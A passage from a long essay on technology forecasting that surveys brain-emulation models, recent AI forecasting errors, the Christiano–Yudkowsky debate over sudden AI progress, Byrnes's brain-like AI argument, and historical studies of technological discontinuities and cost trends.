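In Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, the roadmap becomes a probability distribution. The model picks a required level of detail at random, along with a computing budget of between a million and a billion dollars, and works out when hardware that good will be affordable. It also picks a date within thirty years for the start of serious scanning research, about a decade for the scanning itself, and a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience. An emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

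T = max(T hardware, T scanning, T neuroscience)

Sandberg ran this 100,000 times with different assumptions about the future of computing.

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of the dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off, newer data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Progress levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
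| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The dates cover only the runs that succeed. With the newer data, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is therefore 40% rather than 50%, and it would be lower still after allowing for the possibility that brains can't be emulated at all. (Steady growth gives later dates because its curve misses the recent speed-up in computing.)

Changing the curve moves the median by about fifty years, while the middle half of each version's forecast spans less than thirty. A reader who saw only one version would be far too confident. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines the author's own guesses and that its predictions need "a great deal of salt". All three versions make an emulation before 2040 unlikely. The first gives it a 2.4% chance and the second 10%, and the third puts almost all of the probability much later.

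How much warning people get depends on which step comes last. If it is computing power, people will see emulated insects and mice long before anyone has the computing power to run a human emulation. If it is neuroscience, the scanners and computers will already exist, and someone could go quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people after decades in which the field seemed stuck. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, compares this to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better lockpicks bring no visible benefit until the door opens. Neuroscience came last in 35% of the runs with the newer data and 51% with the older.

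### Bostrom's contrast with artificial intelligence

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a forecaster can be fairly sure emulation won't arrive in the next few years, because it needs scanners, image analysis and computers that don't exist yet. By contrast, someone could in principle write a "seed AI", a modest program able to improve itself, on an ordinary personal computer. Bostrom thought it unlikely that anyone would soon have the necessary insight, but he could not rule it out by pointing to missing equipment.

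The host of the reading group asked why it should be easier to imagine someone sitting down and inventing AI than inventing a way to emulate brains. One reader answered that a theorist with a brilliant idea can start writing the paper the next day, while an experimentalist has to start with a grant application for equipment. One commenter then asked why AI should need only a clever idea, and not the equivalent of years of engineering. Another conceded that AI might take a long series of insights. One participant eventually accepted that AI might take longer than emulation on average but still be more likely to arrive very early.

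That is the easiest version of the contrast to defend, because it concerns what forecasters could rule out and not which technology would come first. AI has since advanced largely through enormous engineering efforts, but in 2014 nobody had shown that these would be necessary.

### Earliest dates and expected dates

An earliest date is one before which a breakthrough is very unlikely, an expected date is a best guess at when it will come, and a latest date is one by which it will almost certainly have come. A list of missing steps helps much more with the earliest date than with the other two because, as Sandberg's formula implies, if every step is necessary, the whole can't finish before its slowest part. If scanning has a 2% chance of being ready by 2035, emulation has at most a 2% chance by then, however fast the neuroscience goes. A forecaster therefore needs to understand only one slow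 step well to set an earliest date.

To set a latest date, a forecaster has to be right about every remaining step. If three independent steps each have a 90% chance of being finished by 2070, there is a 73% chance that all three will be. If the forecaster has missed a fourth independent step with a 50% chance, the true figure is 36%. At worst, forgotten steps leave the earliest date earlier than necessary, but they make the latest date unreliable and the expected date too early. They are one reason fusion missed its target dates while forecasts of its minimum wait held.

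The earliest date has a different weakness, because the list may describe only one way of reaching the goal. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that pessimists often find a flaw in one design and conclude that the goal is out of reach, when "something needs only one path to happen". People who showed that a machine could not flap like a bird would have been wrong to conclude that machines could not fly. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because only one of them had to work. The fastest route sets the arrival date, so an unlisted route can make that date earlier but not later.

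Having many routes to a technology doesn't guarantee that it will arrive quickly. Fusion researchers have tried several shapes of magnetic bottle as well as lasers, and are still decades late. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. If all five depended on solving the same problem, such as making enough tritium, that chance could be close to 10%.

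Gwern accepts that an obstacle blocks a goal if it follows from a law of physics or if every route to the goal passes through the same bottleneck. For example, a proposed method of breeding human embryos over many generations in the laboratory depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and there is probably only one workable way to do that. Writing a whole genome from scratch would serve a similar purpose, and chemists can join the pieces of DNA in many ways, so Gwern would bet on genome synthesis arriving first.

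An estimate of the earliest date a technology could arrive is only as firm as the reason for believing that nobody can avoid the slowest step. A date for brain emulation based on the speed of today's electron microscopes is fairly weak, because Sandberg and Bostrom list possible alternatives, including magnetic scans of frozen brains, and add that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. A date based on computing power is also weak, because a less detailed model of the brain might be enough.

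Fusion is physically possible without the extreme heat it seems to require. Since the 1950s, physicists have known that muons, short-lived particles like heavy electrons, can pull deuterium and tritium close enough to fuse. But making a muon usually takes more energy than the resulting fusions release, and any power station must produce more energy than it uses. A forecaster in 1960 would have been safer basing an earliest date for fusion power on the need to produce net energy than on the difficulty of reaching 100 million degrees.

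## Artificial intelligence and the possibility of an unknown method

For most of its history, artificial intelligence had no list of missing steps like the one for brain emulation, because researchers disagreed about how to make a machine think. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Ten years later the mathematician I. J. Good expected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take a decade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, cites an analysis of 95 such predictions, which found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Many forecasters said that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

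Researchers also disagreed about what kind of program to write. Wright (2026) recalls the old expectation that people would have to link words to meanings by hand. Today's language models start without anything like a dictionary and learn meanings by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. A forecaster who tracked hand-built dictionaries in 1983 would have been tracking the wrong thing, as physicists were when they tracked accelerators before fission.

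### What forecasters can extrapolate

This changed after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes gradually. Most progress since 2012 has come from training such networks with more computation, more data and better algorithms. According to Shah and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Better algorithms also halved the computation a language model needed for a given result about every eight months, which is equivalent to another 2.8-fold increase in computation a year. Together, these trends made each year's largest run about eleven times as effective as the previous year's.

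Each tenfold increase in computation cuts a language model's error in predicting text by about the same percentage. Researchers found in 2020 that this pattern held over a millionfold range of computation. Average scores across many tests are also fairly predictable. When researchers used past results to predict these scores after a tenfold increase in computation, their predictions were off by at most about 20 percentage points.

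Individual abilities are harder to predict, partly because of how people score them. Suppose a problem has ten steps and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%, so steady improvement in the steps looks like a leap in the score. Shah and colleagues think many reported leaps arise this way, but they admit this is only partly reassuring. People usually care whether the whole problem gets solved, and they may not find the smoother measure until after the leap.

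### The forecasting record

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about dangers to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to events that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
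|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are closer to one, since the same general progress lay behind all of them. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 30 to 60 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of these questions were easy for the formula because they concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

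Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved a long way in a short time. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected it in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to ten in two years. AI researchers' estimates barely moved until 2023. Surveyed in 2016, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Shifts this large suggest that the earlier dates were poorly grounded, though the later ones may also be wrong.

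More recent forecasts were also mostly too slow, as Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores 18 months of them, including Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
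| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, was only a little too fast, since events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

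### Sudden jumps or an underrated trend

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors, and both involve a trend that people could already see. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread the scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will forecast 10% after another year and a half, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 32%.

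Forecasts made for the end of 2025 support this explanation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was close on most tests. The forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, where the best result was 40.7%, and 60% for a test of simple computer use, where the best result was 72.6%. The clearest miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was about 20 points too low.

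Progress on a single test was still uneven. One OpenAI model, o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The score rose to 40.7% by the end of 2025 and to 94% by the following September. These three increases multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 15, 2 and 23. Milestones with a yes-or-no answer can be reached even more abruptly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a list of ten things that a forecaster thought AI was unlikely to do that year. One was to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May a Claude model finished one Pokémon game after months of play, and in June a newer model finished another in about 50 hours.

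Research mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Correctly extrapolating benchmark scores would not have prevented this mistake, because it was about what high scores would lead to.

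Most of the measured errors, then, came from underestimating an accelerating trend. This is weak evidence about whether an unfamiliar method could cause a jump, because spending grew enormously over the same years while the method stayed broadly the same.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case against such a jump in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021 and in replies to its readers. He argued that when something is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches to it, and most progress in such fields is gradual by most measures. Anyone who thinks AI will be an exception, he said, has to explain why. One could have given excellent reasons to expect an exception in the case of nuclear weapons. He also expected people to notice a new method in time, because new methods usually start out worse than old ones. In a large field, investors and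 rivals take an interest well before the new method overtakes the old one, so observers can see it catching up.

Yudkowsky thinks AI may resemble a nuclear chain reaction. If each split causes k others on average, and k is below 1, a single split leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) splits in total. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. Similarly, one AI system might improve itself a little and stop, while each improvement to a slightly better system would lead to more than one other. I. J. Good had a version of this idea in 1959, when he guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size.

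Christiano rejected the analogy unless someone could show that heavily funded fields don't behave as he described. The arithmetic partly supports him, because the totals rise steeply before k reaches 1. Fermi's team measured that rise as it built the Chicago pile and could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. But the team knew what to measure, and there is no agreed way to measure k for AI.

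One reader objected that Christiano's forecast depends on how broadly one defines a field. In 1903, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. A defender of Christiano replied that jumps in narrow fields average out in broad ones. That is true, but the average isn't always what matters. The atomic bomb might look like a small advance when averaged over all military technology.

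Christiano was less confident than his argument may suggest. He gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in one year before it had ever doubled in four years, and a 10–20% chance of the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky describes. Even a planner who fully accepted his view would therefore have to take a sudden jump seriously. He thought AI was unlikely to look very different within five years but reasonably likely to within twenty.

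### Smooth in effort, sudden in time

Google DeepMind's plan assumes what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Their reasoning resembles Christiano's. Thousands of researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If work on 100 of these contributes equally and independently to progress, a breakthrough that suddenly doubles one contribution raises the total by only 1%. If researchers need to solve all of the problems, the others will soon hold up progress after a breakthrough on one. Shah and colleagues also cite historical surveys in which large jumps were rare.

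Their assumption does not guarantee smooth progress over time, because AI systems may do more and more of the research. In a simple model, doubling the total research effort on software doubles its efficiency r times. If AI systems supply that effort, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last when r is above 1, and later when r is below 1. An estimate for computer chess put r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is slightly more than one standard error away. Estimates for several other kinds of software were typically above 1 but too uncertain to show whether r exceeds 1. The model leaves out experiments, which require computation and could slow progress. Even so, progress that is smooth per unit of research could be very sudden in calendar time.

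Shah and colleagues make an exception for a change of paradigm, a switch to a fundamentally different way of building AI, which they say would make many of their plans inappropriate. They consider it unlikely in the near future because companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current method and no rival looks nearly as promising. Those are good reasons to expect a rival to get little money, but much weaker reasons to think that no better method exists. Christiano's argument from crowded fields also applies least to a neglected method. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the rising cost of the current method gives companies a reason to look for a cheaper one.

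### Byrnes's brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a far more efficient AI method exists but has not been found. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, which he considers a single general-purpose learning algorithm. Nobody knows how it works, but its design can't be very long, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. People used that same design, unchanged, to invent farming, science and rockets.

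Byrnes guesses that someone will find such a method in 5 to 25 years. He thinks a machine as capable as a person could learn and run on about one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into training the leading language model of 2022. He also thinks researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of work, over two years at most, to get from the first impressive results to a machine far better than people at almost everything. It might take no time if a single training run achieved both.

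He expects this speed because of how he thinks the method would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gives them much human knowledge at once. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person, but very little more to go far beyond it. Until a brain-like learner caught up with language models, it would look like a minor research topic, and few people would be watching it.

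Critics answer that developers would have speed, scale and the ability to copy a program early on, and could use them to make up for a weak algorithm, so useful but limited versions would appear first. Byrnes replies that progress is gradual only if something slow holds it back, and he can't think of anything that would hold back a brain-like learner after its first impressive results. This part of his argument is weak, because fusion forecasters also failed to foresee some of the obstacles that delayed them. Several of Byrnes's readers also doubted that the brain's design is simple.

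Another reader questioned the hardware estimate. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. If that is right, storing them would take about 1,250 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A hobbyist couldn't afford that many, but a leading AI company easily could, so the objection affects who could build the machine more than how suddenly it might arrive.

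The mathematical results of 2026 count against one part of Byrnes's view. He had expected language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines, that were naturally limited to existing human knowledge. Some readers had argued that models could go beyond it by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the new proofs suggest that they were right. The proofs don't show that the current method is the most efficient one, though, and more capable models might help someone find a better one. In July 2026 Byrnes added that much of the steady improvement in language-model algorithms comes from features peculiar to those models, such as their heavy use of data and computation. A brain-like method might therefore not need as long a series of improvements.

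### When a new method might come

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough and asks how long a replacement might take. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting n more. The chance that it ends within the next m years is then

m / (n + m)

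which is almost the same as Laplace's rule. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, nine years earlier, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Modern deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, dates from about 2010, and the same formula gives about 24% for an advance of that size within five years.

These figures depend heavily on a single interval. One can check the second figure by counting the advances of that size on Astral Codex Ten's list, which are neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Three in about 75 years is a 4% chance per year, or 18% over five years. The two estimates are close, but both would be higher if they accounted for the rapid growth in the number of researchers.

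Astral Codex Ten predicts that a new method will take over where language models stall and that progress will continue at about the same rate. This is plausible if the new method needs as much computation as the old one. If it needs far less, as Byrnes believes, companies could run it on hardware they already own, and progress could jump above the old trend at once. Even a method without this advantage might give less warning than the last one did. Companies spent most of the five years between the 2017 transformer design and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the chips, so much of the period in which Christiano expects people to notice a new method could disappear.

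If there is a 20% chance of a new method within five years, and a 20% chance that Byrnes is right about how quickly it would improve, then the chance of a jump of his kind within five years is 4%. Both numbers are illustrative and neither is well founded, but anyone who puts the chance below 0.1% needs a strong argument against at least one of them.

### What each view implies for preparation

If progress is roughly continuous, developers can extend current trends, prepare for the abilities they expect from the next few increases in scale, and correct their mistakes as they go. Shah and colleagues' approach can still work if surprises are not too large, too frequent or too general. They also favour safety measures that a company could introduce quickly, because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to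 be, and at some point they become impractical.

Byrnes would start work now on the safety of brain-like AI, including ways to test it in isolation, because he expects almost no time between the first clear sign and a superhuman machine. He has little hope for rules based on monitoring large data centres, since tens of thousands of groups might be able to train such a system. One of his readers suggested that limits on computation could even speed up the search for efficient methods. Byrnes's programme risks spending years on the wrong candidate, as Szilard did with beryllium. But unlike nanofactories, brains already exist for researchers to study.

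Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off, and that people have to act while they are still uncertain because there may never be a clearer warning. The first claim is correct, and the shifting Metaculus dates illustrate it well. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, it counts equally against anyone who says that the decisive step is imminent. It also doesn't settle what to do, and their call for action soon depends on a separate claim, that AI smarter than people would be lethal.

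Planners can now use AI forecasters to follow the visible trend cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, while hiring a team of superforecasters still takes weeks and thousands of dollars. Nobody yet knows how well they perform on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Whether an obscure research topic will turn into a new kind of AI is another such question, and it is particularly hard because there are so few past cases to check the answers against.

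## How often technology jumps, and how typical the cases are

People remember the chain reaction and the copper-oxide superconductors partly because they came so abruptly, while gradual improvements, such as those in batteries, are less memorable. A handful of famous cases therefore can't show how often technology jumps. Kokotajlo's remedy was to list technologies that broke with past trends, whether or not anyone foresaw them, and then check how many surprised the experts. He had also worked on the largest attempt at such a list, by the research group AI Impacts.

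### A survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they came from readers, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for historical data and kept what they could measure, which came to 38 trends (37 by another of the group's counts). They had not yet investigated about fifty of the suggestions when they wrote up the results.

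The size of each jump is the time the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce the improvement, minus the time that actually passed. For example, the liner Mauretania set a transatlantic record of about 26 knots in 1909, and in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a converted bomber, at about 106 knots. The ships' record had risen from 8 knots in 1838 to 26 in 1909, or roughly 0.25 knots a year, and at that rate another 80 knots would have taken about 315 years. Ten years had passed, so the jump was about 305 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) uses a different set of earlier crossings and gets 351 years.

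The answer depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If the ships' record was growing at a constant rate of about 1.7% a year, the same flight was only 75 years ahead of its time. The researchers used either a straight line or constant percentage growth, whichever they judged the better fit. The steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years early on either trend. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and on a curve that reflects this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

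Grace therefore separates "robust" jumps, which clearly depart from an established trend, from the rest. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and five produced robust ones of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but their earlier trends were too unclear for this to mean much. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the sizes of most of the ten largest robust jumps.

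| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
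| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its progress. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound, because the researchers were looking for trends that jump.

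Some scholars doubt that such jumps exist. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, concluded from earlier research that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. They argued that in a fast-improving field, gaps in the records can make steady progress look like a jump. If a technology improves by 40% a year and historians have only two figures, ten years apart, they will see a single 29-fold improvement.

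Gaps in the records are a good reason to distrust many of the 48 unclear cases. Two cotton gins of the 1700s appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because hardly any records of earlier gins survive. The method also finds a jump of 1,465 years in Columbus's second crossing, which was faster than his first partly because he knew where he was going. But missing records can't explain the telegraph's jump, because there was no cable under the Atlantic before 1858.

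### Thresholds, new physics and ambitious engineers

Several of the ten jumps came from steady progress that did not appear in the record until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), as fast as the best liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a crossing required a range of around 1,600 miles, and engineers made planes faster while they extended the range. The first crossing, in 1919, therefore added sixteen years of improvement in speed to the transatlantic record at once.

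For missiles, physics sets the size of the jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast the whole way. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle to travel a distance R has a horizontal speed of

v = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, this comes to roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across in 1945 flew at 288 knots. No slow version of an intercontinental missile was possible, so the first one was bound to break the record by an enormous margin unless planes had become just as fast by then.

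Only two of the ten jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, came from new physical effects, so these two main cases in this report are unusual even among jumps. Grace wonders whether basic science is especially likely to cause jumps, but guesses that the twentieth century had about seventy scientific advances of that importance, and the eight trends closest to basic physics did not jump unusually often.

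Other jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme result and could pay for it. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a gigantic ship was worth building. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable, raising money again after each failure. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. The shells rose about 42 kilometres, nearly six times as high as the balloon that held the previous record on AI Impacts' list. The gun may have been feasible years before anyone wanted one.

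Jumps were also much more common in features that were not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of all kinds, compared with 0.7 for the others. Shipping companies competed openly for the fastest Atlantic crossing, for example, and the biggest jump in that record from 1841 to 1909 was ten years' worth of progress. This supports Christiano's argument that progress is gradual where many people are trying hard, but only weakly, because the trends are few and were deliberately chosen.

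### Which jumps an observer could have foreseen

Most of the ten would not have surprised someone following the right work. The pyramid, the ship and the bridge took years to build in plain view. The telegraph companies' attempts were public too, and by 1866 people knew a cable could work because the first one had carried messages for about a month. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and several crews were preparing to compete for it. Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and working out how fast they would have to go to cross an ocean.

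Governments, however, prepared the Paris Gun and the atomic bomb in secret, so insiders had notice and the targets had little or none. The superconductor of 1987 is the only one of the ten that nobody could have seen under way a few years earlier. The discovery of fission would be a second if we counted it instead of the bomb. This sorting is a matter of judgement, but on any reasonable version, large jumps are several times as common as large jumps that surprise the specialists.

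A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the airspeed record in 1956, the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a planner who has just failed to predict a jump should prepare for more fast progress.

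### Fifty technologies chosen for other reasons

Estimating how common jumps are requires a list of technologies that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. The forecaster Nuño Sempere used Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records his judgment of each technology, usually made after reading its Wikipedia article. For example, he classed aviation as a "Big" jump because, in his view, the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

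Of 50 technologies, Sempere thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Sempere then assumed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8% of the 50.

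Even these figures may be too high. Sempere suspects that someone interested in jumps will see too many of them. A researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts survey added that some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field may well contain a jump even if jumps are rare in any single technology. Sempere found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, which weakens this objection. But with so few entries, a real difference could easily go undetected.

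The assumption about how many technologies would pass the stricter test could also be too low. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps, and three of them passed. At that rate, five of the twelve would pass instead of four. Sempere also thinks the test excludes real jumps that are poorly documented. One example is the fall in book prices after Europeans began printing, which AI Impacts did not count because an earlier switch from parchment to paper seems to have cut prices by about as much.

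Sempere also estimated that, leaving out printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will eventually jump. If 8% to 10% of technologies do, the overall chance of a large robust jump is about 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because one number comes from trends chosen for their jumps and the other from a rough guess about how many jumps would survive closer study.

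### Small steps in electronic components

Progress can be uneven on a much smaller scale than the century-long jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million product entries from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors. They picked 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, and tracked the best products on sale each year. They counted an advance whenever the record improved by more than about 26% from one year of data to the next.

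Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. Across 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the total gain on average, compared with a third if progress were steady.

These numbers are weaker evidence about technology than they appear, because the method itself creates some of the steps. A record can only rise or stay flat, and every three-year period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. If equal advances came purely at random in 11% of years, the rate observed in a larger set of 204 capabilities, the first year would still supply about 89% of the three-year gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their method partly creates the steps, and that they have not compared the results with a model of smooth progress.

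Their forecasting test is more useful to a planner. They tried to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year, first using four facts about each record's history and then adding twenty indicators, including competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. The model became about four percentage points less likely to rank a year with an advance above a year without one. It also became overconfident. Advances given a 20% to 30% chance happened only 10.7% of the time.

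An office that watches for breakthroughs shouldn't assume that more data will produce better warnings. But this test covered only products already on sale, so it can't show how a technology without a prototype would arrive, or whether laboratory results would give warning of it. It also left out prices, sales and what customers needed.

### Costs that follow a trend

Costs are far more predictable than those advances. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple forecasting rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. Using only data from before a past date, they extended the recent average rate of change and compared the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

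In their model, a technology's cost changes by a typical percentage each year plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has used. Costs and errors are on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps stand for equal percentage changes. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true average rate. The actual errors were larger than this, because a good year tends to follow a good year. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula described the errors well at every distance they tried.

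Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and the central forecast from 2013 was that their price would fall by about four-fifths by 2030. The forecast also included about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Planners can use a forecast like this to see how large the uncertainty is. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in trends happened but were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, and they saw little sign that extreme errors were more frequent than their model predicted. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict.

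This finding is compatible with the jumps in AI Impacts' survey, because the two studies looked at different things. A product's cost depends on many materials and processes, so a breakthrough in one usually changes the total only slightly. The 53 technologies were also all in production and getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond had data on 66 but dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen.

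More importantly, each of their trends follows a single technology, so the arrival of a rival may not affect it. Alcock and Brown's flight likewise did not affect the speed record for passenger liners, which stayed at 26 knots until another ship raised it to just under 28 in 1929. Someone forecasting liner speeds in 1909 would have done quite well but missed the most important change in how people cross the Atlantic, which was the move from ships to planes.

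### Expected and unexpected combinations

Patents offer another way to measure surprise. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* sorts American patents into 438 classes. Two classes become linked the first time a patent draws on both. Each year, the researchers scored every unlinked pair by the popularity of the two classes and the similarity of their uses. They counted a link as expected once the pair's score passed a set threshold.

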